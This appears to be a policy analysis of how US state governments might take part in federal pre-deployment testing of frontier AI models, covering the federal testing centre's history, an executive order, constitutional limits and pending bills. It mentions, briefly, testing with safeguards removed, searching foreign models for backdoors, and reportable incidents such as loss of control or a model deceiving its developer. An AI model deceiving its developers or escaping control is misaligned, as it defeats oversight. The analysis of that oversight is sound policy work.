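# State Government Roles in Federal Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

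## How the federal government tests frontier AI models today

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the United States, a small federal centre tests many of them, often before the public can use them. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Developers take part by agreement, as no federal statute requires them to submit models for testing.

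State governments are not part of this arrangement. Several have passed AI laws, and all have hospitals, utilities and police departments to protect. A state official who wants to know what an unreleased model can do has few places to ask, and the federal centre is the obvious one. Whether the state could get an answer, or even take part in the testing, depends on how the testing works, who controls it and what the developers agreed to.

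### What happens in an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A pre-deployment evaluation is done before the model's public release. The official outline of federal pre-deployment evaluations is NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since been renamed.

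Testing starts when the developer gives the centre access to a model, before or after its release, often with the safeguards weakened or removed. A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so testers who saw only refusals would learn how well the refusals work but little about what the model can do without them. Those capabilities matter because users do find ways around safeguards, and someone who stole a copy of the model could remove them altogether. Weakening the safeguards also gives testers a model more dangerous than the product on sale, so the developer has reason to care who else takes part in the testing.

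Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the centre's main concerns in June 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) describes a recent chemistry benchmark called DualChem, a standardized test for AI models. Scale AI, a company that builds such tests, developed it with the centre under a research agreement announced in February 2025. Experts curated its 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Older chemistry benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure might yield a useful material or a harmful one. The developers wanted to learn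 about "uplift", the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows.

Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Their judgements of how risky a question was differed widely from the experts'. When a model recognized a question as possibly dual-use, it usually still answered it. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, would have expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but her team found no such pattern.

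These are the company's own figures, and they are only indirect evidence of uplift. Uplift is the difference between what a novice can do with the model and without it, so measuring it requires human participants as well as test questions. A model that scores 67% on DualChem may or may not bring a beginner closer to a working synthesis.

Good test questions also have to be kept private. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, meaning they score well on the familiar questions without having the general skill. Governments therefore need their own tests, with the data withheld. Each additional office that holds a copy, state or federal, is another place from which the questions could leak.

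Agents are harder to test than chatbots. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used flight booking as an example in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake and still pass that check, and only someone who looks through all the steps will notice. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

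The findings go to federal agencies and to the developer, who may improve the product but does not have to. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part in the testing. They also give regular feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of interagency experts that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

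Publishing the results is the last step, and it has always been optional. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentioned in May 2026. But CAISI's early agreements with American developers did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

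### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up in November 2023 after President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) reported the appointment of Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, as the institute's head of AI safety. His job included overseeing evaluations related to national security, so the institute was already working on national security before the change of administration.

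In 2024 the institute reached its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give NIST access to its major new models before and after public release. The agreements were voluntary, but Biden's order separately required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the agreements remained in effect.

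Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the centre was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in foreign systems. The listed partners were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence community, with no state bodies among them.

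The renamed centre kept testing models, although observers had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment, assess them after release and conduct joint research. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding, which brought the number of developers to five. NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that the developers had not released. The announcement did not list the evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how many took place before release or what they tested.

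The latest name dates from autumn 2026. In September, Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, according to Executive Gov's article on a similar change at the Pentagon, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, less than a month after the May agreements, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave other agencies the lead in a new testing scheme (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, among others,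 but the order does not mention CAISI.

Under the scheme, a developer training a model that seems unusually good at hacking can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials assess it through a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the federal government access to it, under confidentiality, security and nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly select those partners, who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The developer can decline at every point, and under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

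Under the order, the review period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may happen before public release. Short press accounts tend to be imprecise about this timing. Agence France-Presse, in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, described a review 30 days before public release. The scheme is narrower than the centre's work because Section 3 covers cyber capabilities but not biology or chemistry.

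According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary scheme could miss dangers if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch errors. The order is ambiguous on this point. Three departments develop the benchmarking process together, and "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, the individual model, or both. Liu's reading is still reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it because the process is classified.

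Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, serve as third-party assessors and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add an outside check but no state check.

Companies may also be less free to refuse testing than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Congressional Research Service mentions, without giving details, that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers who remember that episode have a motive to cooperate that isn't written into any agreement.

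The order set a deadline of 1 August 2026 for the framework. A White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The next day, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to finalize the review process, according to The Standard, so the framework may have been finished only on the government's side.

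It did come out that the review would apply only to closed models, which developers control, and not to open ones, which users can download and alter. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, saw a "deeper problem" in the country's lack of a statutory, predictable process for evaluating the security of frontier models. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still had not released the framework.

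### The centre since June 2026

The week after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also told CAISI to take down the May announcement of the new agreements. CAISI continued testing and coordinating with other agencies internally.

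The account relies on unnamed people, some of whom were plainly on one side of a dispute. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had directed a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had talked to the administration about preserving the centre's power. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow deployment. But later events support the account's central claim. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press described the centre as no longer publishing its research. DualChem became public in October through Scale, the private partner.

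The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April 2026 before the White House forced him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in early November.

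Control was meanwhile shifting towards the White House. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. Lutnick had invited the same two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

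In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement or a looser version of it. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be changed or withheld out of deference to the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre, which gets $10 million a year, more prominence and perhaps more money. In either case, a state's request to CAISSI may reach the White House, regardless of the centre's formal reporting line.

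The newest federal activity concerns the companies' own safety checks. Six developers signed a voluntary accord with the administration in September. On 3 December they agreed with officials to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to aim for board committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked in November what part government testing plays if the largest companies hire their own evaluators, a question the December deadlines leave open.

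### Where this leaves the states

No state has a permanent role in the parts of this process that the government has made public. The testing agreements are between developers and the federal centre. A company that hands over a model with its safeguards off has agreed to testing by federal staff, so a state that wanted to join would need consent from both the company and the centre. NIST referred to evaluators "from across government", but they work through an interagency taskforce, which in Washington means one made up of federal agencies. NIST did not make clear in its announcement whether the centre may share findings with a state.

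Executive Order 14409 mentions state and local authorities once, in Section 2(c)(iii), which directs Homeland Security to make it easier for them to get cybersecurity tools and services, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". States could then use these models for their own defence, but the provision gives them no part in testing them. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for the expanded services. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a state could not sue on the basis of the order alone if federal officials turned it away.

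States might be able to get early access to models through the "trusted partners" clause. The Federal Register text does not limit partners to private companies, and a state that runs water systems or defends its own networks could argue that it serves the clause's purpose. It would have to persuade both the developer and the federal government, and there are no public criteria it could cite. A state that succeeded would get early access to a model but not the federal test results. It could then run its own tests if it had the skill and the terms allowed. The framework may contain rules on this, or even a role for states, but it is unpublished, so nobody outside the process can check.

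States also lost a source of information when the public reports stopped. Federal agencies on the TRAINS Taskforce can communicate directly with the centre, but a state attorney general's office had only the published assessments, which anyone could read without an agreement or a clearance.

Congress could make testing compulsory. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require pre-deployment evaluation of certain models, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines security testing for frontier models. Under a compulsory scheme, the evaluation itself would no longer require each company's consent, but a state would still need a provision allowing it to take part.

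## What the Constitution and federal law allow states to do

No court appears to have decided whether a state may take part in a federal test of an AI model, so lawyers would have to argue from older cases about handguns, sports betting and coal mines. Those cases are fairly clear that Congress may invite states to take part and that a state may decline, but that a state cannot insist on being included. It is less clear what agreements the federal centre may sign with a state, and how much state AI law Congress will displace.

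### Congress may invite states but not conscript them

The Tenth Amendment leaves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The Supreme Court has derived a rule against "commandeering" from this amendment and the Constitution's general design. Under this rule, Congress may regulate people and companies directly, but it may not order state governments to regulate them.

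The leading case is *Printz v. United States* (1997). The Brady Act required local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a federal system was ready. Two sheriffs sued, and the Court ruled for them 5–4, even though the task was small and temporary. By the same rule, Congress could not order a state laboratory to test models for CAISI.

*Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) applied the rule to a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow. The Court struck down the statute because Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law or forbid it to pass one. The Court reasoned in part that voters need to know whom to blame. If state officials had to approve a model on federal orders and someone then used it to attack a hospital, voters could not easily tell which government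 was to blame.

*Murphy* still allows preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, even though a preemption clause tells states what they may not do. To be valid, the clause must place duties on private parties or give them rights. The Court's example was the airline deregulation statute, which is worded as a ban on state laws but in effect gives airlines a right to set fares free of state control. The AI clauses discussed below are worded the same way and would probably be upheld as part of a bill that regulates developers. A bare ban on state AI laws would be easier to challenge, though the airline example suggests that it might be upheld too.

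### A state cannot command a federal agency

States may not tax or control the federal government's operations, a rule lawyers call intergovernmental immunity. The Supreme Court established it in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), after Maryland tried to tax the Bank of the United States. *Hancock v. Train* (1976) is closer to AI testing. The Court held that Kentucky could not require federal facilities to obtain state air-pollution permits because Congress had not clearly consented. Congress consented the next year by amending the Clean Air Act.

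A state law could not make CAISI admit an observer, delay a test or hand over results unless Congress agreed. A state subpoena would not help much. Under *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), an agency may let only senior officials decide whether to release its records, and federal appeals courts have stopped state courts from enforcing subpoenas against federal employees. To contest a refusal, a state would normally have to go to federal court.

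Developers have much less protection. A state may generally apply its laws to a company that works with the federal government, as long as it does not single that company out for doing so. Washington State, for example, made it easier for federal contractors' workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim workers' compensation. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court unanimously struck down the law because it treated the federal government's contractors worse than other employers. A state that wanted test results from developers would be safer asking all of them than only those that test with CAISI.

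### Congress may offer states a role on conditions

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Court upheld a federal statute that offered states a substantial role without requiring them to accept it. The 1977 statute let each state regulate surface coal mining itself if its programme met federal minimum standards. The Interior Department would regulate mining in states that chose not to. The Court held that this did not commandeer the states, because a state could leave the whole burden to the federal government. Congress could have displaced state mining law altogether, so it could also offer states a part in the federal scheme.

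This technique, called conditional preemption, is one of the legal foundations of cooperative federalism, in which federal and state governments share the administration or enforcement of one federal scheme. Congress has not yet used it for AI testing, but could do so by letting states that meet federal security standards send evaluators and having CAISSI test alone where no state qualifies.

Congress can also attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let it withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. But in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funding to make them expand the programme. The statute must also state the conditions clearly, under *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). A modest grant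 for state testing staff would fit within these limits.

### What the centre can sign with a state

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, as the Supreme Court emphasized in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). CAISI has no statute of its own because Commerce Department officials created it within NIST, so it has to rely on the powers of NIST or the department.

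Those powers look wide enough for an agreement with a state. NIST's founding statute lets it perform its functions for state and municipal governments, usually for a fee. The Stevenson-Wydler Act lets federal laboratories make cooperative research and development agreements with state and local bodies as well as companies. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. A third statute allows the Commerce Department to run joint projects with public agencies on matters of mutual interest, with the costs divided fairly. NIST has also long worked with states on weights and measures. It publishes technical requirements for devices such as petrol pumps and shop scales, and state officials enforce them.

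All of these powers are optional, so a state could not use them to force CAISI to sign an agreement. An agreement could not give the state powers that CAISI lacks, such as a veto over a model's release, and CAISI could not hand its own decisions to a state. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the FCC had unlawfully passed a decision to state commissions without authority from Congress. The court accepted, however, that an agency may take advice and facts from outsiders. A state evaluator could therefore run tests and recommend a finding, but a federal official would have to decide whether to adopt it.

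The developer may also have to agree, depending on what the state would receive. CAISI gets unreleased models on terms the developer has accepted. If those terms allow only federal staff to have access, the centre would break the agreement by admitting a state tester, and the developer could stop cooperating. The centre also needs permission to share confidential company information, because the Stevenson-Wydler Act forbids laboratories to disclose a research partner's trade secrets. It could probably share test methods that its staff wrote without using company information, unless an agreement covered those as well. A joint federal and state evaluation of an open model would avoid most of the consent problem, but the state would learn nothing from it about unreleased American systems.

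The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would change the centre's legal basis. Section 102 would establish CAISI by statute within the Commerce Department and authorize $100 million a year for 2027–2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. That is ten times its present budget. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, adds that the centre would move out of NIST and become a quasi-regulatory agency. It could then no longer assume it had NIST's powers to work with states, so a drafter who wanted it to make agreements with states would be wise to include that power in the bill. The centre would not license models. The draft relies on private audits and gives no federal agency a veto over release, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

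### Preemption without a statute

The current dispute over preemption began with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The moratorium would have applied to most state laws that restricted or regulated AI models or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and it offered almost nothing in exchange. The vote is good evidence that senators did not want a broad moratorium on those terms, but weaker evidence of how they would view a narrow preemption clause attached to real federal rules.

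The administration then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

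Butler is right on the basic point that a president can direct federal lawyers but cannot displace state law by order unless a statute or the Constitution supports it. The task force must persuade a court that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution, for instance by burdening interstate commerce too heavily. The funding condition also needs support in the broadband statute.

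In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put forward another theory in a proposed policy statement and sought comment on it. The statement says that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC answered that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) supports EPIC's position. In that case, the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration, in the introduction to a regulation, that federal law displaced certain state lawsuits. Colorado had replaced its law in May, before any court ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, so those suits produced no precedent.

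None of this prevents a state from asking to join a federal evaluation. The order and the proposed statement are aimed at laws that states impose on companies, and a state that observes a CAISI test by agreement isn't regulating anyone. The practical risk is political, since federal officials who are suing a state over its AI law may be reluctant to invite its experts.

### The three-year clause and the bill that replaced it

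Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft bill to regulate AI on 4 June 2026, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). For three years, Section 121 would preempt any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model.

Whether the clause covers evaluations depends largely on the word "development". Bullock quotes the draft's definition, which includes a developer's pre-release work evaluating a model and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. A state law that required a pre-deployment evaluation, set a passing score or required developers to give state testers access would almost certainly fall under the clause. A voluntary agreement between a state and CAISSI would not, because it is not a law regulating development.

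Careful wording would probably not protect a state's testing law from preemption. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does as well as what it is called. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk. The Court treated the ban as an order to slaughterhouses, whose handling of such animals was already governed by federal law. By analogy, a state could not ban the sale of untested models and claim to be regulating only sales. Bullock admits that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so his view is a forecast. He reads the phrase as narrower than "relating to", which appears in some other statutes, but broader than "expressly regulates", the test in the federal law on spam email.

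The draft exempts general laws, rules on how people use AI after release and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, authority that the draft itself grants to states. The last exemption does little for state participation because the draft grants states little authority. It lets state attorneys general receive certain reports and seek injunctions, but it gives states no role in CAISI's testing. Section 401 may give states a limited way to take part. It would create a testbed programme in which national laboratories and NIST work with "public and private sector entities" to assess AI systems. A state agency is a public sector entity in the ordinary sense, so it could ask to join, although the sponsors' summary of the section does not mention states.

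Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors had since split the draft into 11 bills, and that the House Science Committee cleared those assigned to it in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The main safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which was introduced on 23 July and referred to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

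Its narrower preemption clause would bar states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets and includes no three-year limit. Press reports have confused the two texts. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia seems to have meant the June draft when he criticized a three-year clause in the "Frontier AI Act" at a panel on 1 December.

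It isn't clear whether this clause would stop a state from testing models itself. A developer would argue that a compulsory test by state employees is a third-party audit. The state could answer that the bill uses the term for private auditors, and that a government laboratory isn't one. The bill preserves state procurement rules, so a state could probably still refuse to buy a model unless the seller let it run tests.

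On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that replaced the clause with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive and weaker ones would be preempted. She had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Floor preemption might allow a state testing requirement, but someone would have to decide whether that requirement was more protective. A second test before release could catch a danger that the first one missed, but it could also delay a security improvement or give more people access to a dangerous model.

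In late November, Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills not passed by then lapse. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and President Trump can veto what they pass. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

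### The case for one national process

The preemption debate is mostly about who may regulate developers. Some of the arguments apply to testing better than others do.

Supporters of a single process argue that the gravest AI risks are national, since a model that helps someone attack a power grid is equally dangerous in every state. Few dispute this. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

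Another premise is that only the federal government has the capacity. Bullock, though he opposes the draft's preemption clause, believes that the federal government has orders of magnitude more regulatory expertise and resources than the states, and he doubts that Illinois could run a complex auditing programme for out-of-state technology companies. This is a good reason for federal leadership but a weaker reason for excluding a state that can supply a few competent people, especially when the federal centre has had trouble keeping a director.

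The sponsors mainly argue that state rules could conflict. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promised developers a "single, clear national standard", and her co-sponsor Scott Peters warned of a "fifty-state patchwork". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made a similar case on the December panel. He pointed to online safety laws in some states, which require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it.

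CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and provides almost no evidence about the cost of a second safety test. Separate state tests could well conflict, since two governments might set different thresholds and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The argument against a patchwork of state rules is therefore strong when applied to fifty testing regimes. It is weak when applied to states joining a single federal evaluation, because their participation would not add a second verdict.

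Secrecy is a better argument against that seat, although the sponsors do not make it in their announcement. The added risk of a leak would depend on how many states are involved and what they see. Two vetted state employees working inside a federal facility are a much smaller risk than fifty offices with their own copies.

Developers have taken different positions on state AI regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies cooperate voluntarily with a federal AI body and get relief from state AI bills in return. If companies see federal testing as part of such an exchange, they may resist letting states regain influence through the testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium that June, and in September the company endorsed California's frontier AI bill while saying it would prefer a federal standard. Both companies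 took these positions before the current bills existed, and neither position shows whether the company would admit a state evaluator.

### The case for a second set of eyes

On 16 June 2026, state lawmakers from both parties asked Congress to reject the draft's three-year clause, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) counted 203 signers from 42 states. They argued that states need the freedom to respond to new harms, and that technology companies would use the clause to challenge laws in court that it was never meant to cover.

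The signers also complained that the draft had no federal framework to replace state protections. That is too sweeping, because the draft set detailed duties for frontier developers, but it is fairer for laws on copyright, discrimination and children, where the draft offered much less. The letter did not discuss federal model testing, so it supports state participation only indirectly, as part of a general case against leaving AI to one government.

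Applied to testing, that case begins with the possibility that federal evaluators fail or come under political pressure, and the evidence for this is good. White House officials have reportedly halted the centre's public reports and forced out a director. Bullock also points to June 2026, when the government used export controls to bring about the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5. It seemed to him that officials were caught by surprise and improvised, without giving the company due process. A second government reviewing the same evidence might have noticed the problem earlier or questioned the response.

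That would help only if the second government were independent. State officials answer to different voters, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the November elections, according to Lau and colleagues. But the White House can pressure states too. In February 2026 it told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier AI bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. A state that is independent of the White House may still not be neutral. Its attorney general may want evidence for a lawsuit against a developer, or for a campaign against the president, as much as an accurate test.

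To catch a mistake, the state would also need more than the centre's conclusions, because it could not tell from those alone whether someone had softened them. It would need the underlying results or a test of its own, and if it reused the federal questions and methods, it might repeat the federal error. A state can provide a real check only with deep access, which also makes leaks more likely. General appeals to uniformity or redundancy cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on how many people see which material and under what controls.

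Organizations other than states could also provide a second check on federal evaluations. The sponsors would license private verification organizations, and Liu has proposed federally funded research centres. Either could probably check the federal work with fewer new participants. But companies would choose and pay the private auditors, and research centres depend on federal money. A state's authority doesn't depend on company payments or federal funding, and a state can act on what it learns under its own laws, to the extent that Congress leaves those laws in place. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which broadly supports the FRONTIER Act, wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The bill gives federal officials 180 days to write its main rules. If preemption began before they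 finished, states would lose their power over frontier developers while the federal system was still being built.

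## Forms of participation, from receiving results to testing jointly

A state could take part in a federal evaluation by receiving the results, advising on what to test, watching the tests, lending staff, testing jointly with the centre, or carrying out part of the work itself. The later forms in this list generally let a state check more for itself, but they also require more expertise and give it access to more secret information. None of them is a standing arrangement for frontier models today, but federal law already allows some of them. The federal nuclear regulator has had a written policy on similar cooperation since 1989.

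### What the federal bills offer

Several bills in Congress would put federal testing on a statutory footing. None of them gives states a place in it.

Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 8516, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), in April. It would establish the centre within NIST, with evaluations among its permitted activities. One listed purpose is to "increase the understanding of State, local, and Tribal governments" about AI safety and security, which makes states an audience. The centre would coordinate with five federal officials and get outside help from a consortium of academics, federal laboratories, companies and civil society groups. A researcher at a state university could join as an academic, but a state health department doesn't fit any of the four groups.

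The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, has a similar gap. The centre would meet "Federal agencies and the private sector" twice a year to share advice on building evaluations, and would coordinate on test facilities with "allies and international partners". A friendly foreign government would therefore have a firmer claim to work with the centre than a U.S. state would. A clause more promising for states would create a testing programme, run by NIST and the Energy Department, in which federal laboratories work with "public and private sector entities" to conduct evaluations. A state agency could apply as a public sector entity, as it could under the similar programme in the June draft of the Great American AI Act.

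Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, would make testing compulsory. Under Title VI, anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join an Energy Department evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it. A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million a day. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed an Energy Department programme of the same name in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

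Under Title VI, test reports would go to "participating entities" and recommendations to Congress. Another part of Blackburn's bill would let state attorneys general sue AI companies, but the bill gives state officials no role in the testing. A state laboratory might try to qualify under a clause on "independent third-party assessments", which the department would arrange "to the extent feasible". The department would choose who did these assessments, and they would be classified.

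According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, the June draft would have the centre "evaluate AI systems and monitor AI progress". The summary does not mention a role for states in that work. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists the centre's expected partners, all of them federal.

The FRONTIER Act has no section on the centre's tests, but the bill text on Trahan's House website calls for a federal technical assessment in one situation. Before the Commerce Secretary issues a final order suspending a model as an imminent catastrophic risk, the department must apply any relevant test methods it has published. The Secretary would then notify four congressional committees and publish the order with redactions, so states would learn of it at the same time as the public.

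### Receiving results

The simplest arrangement is a confidentiality agreement under which the centre sends its findings to a state or briefs a state official. The centre could offer this if the developer's terms allowed it, but no bill would require the centre to.

Congress has a more detailed proposal, but it covers documents about developers rather than the centre's own test results. Under the June draft, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and all audit and assessment reports from independent verification organizations, the licensed bodies that would check how developers handle risk. They could also ask a court for an injunction against a developer that broke the rules.

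The FRONTIER Act keeps the opt-in, and an attorney general who opted in would receive two kinds of report. First, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Such incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Second, large developers would summarize, normally every three months, the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

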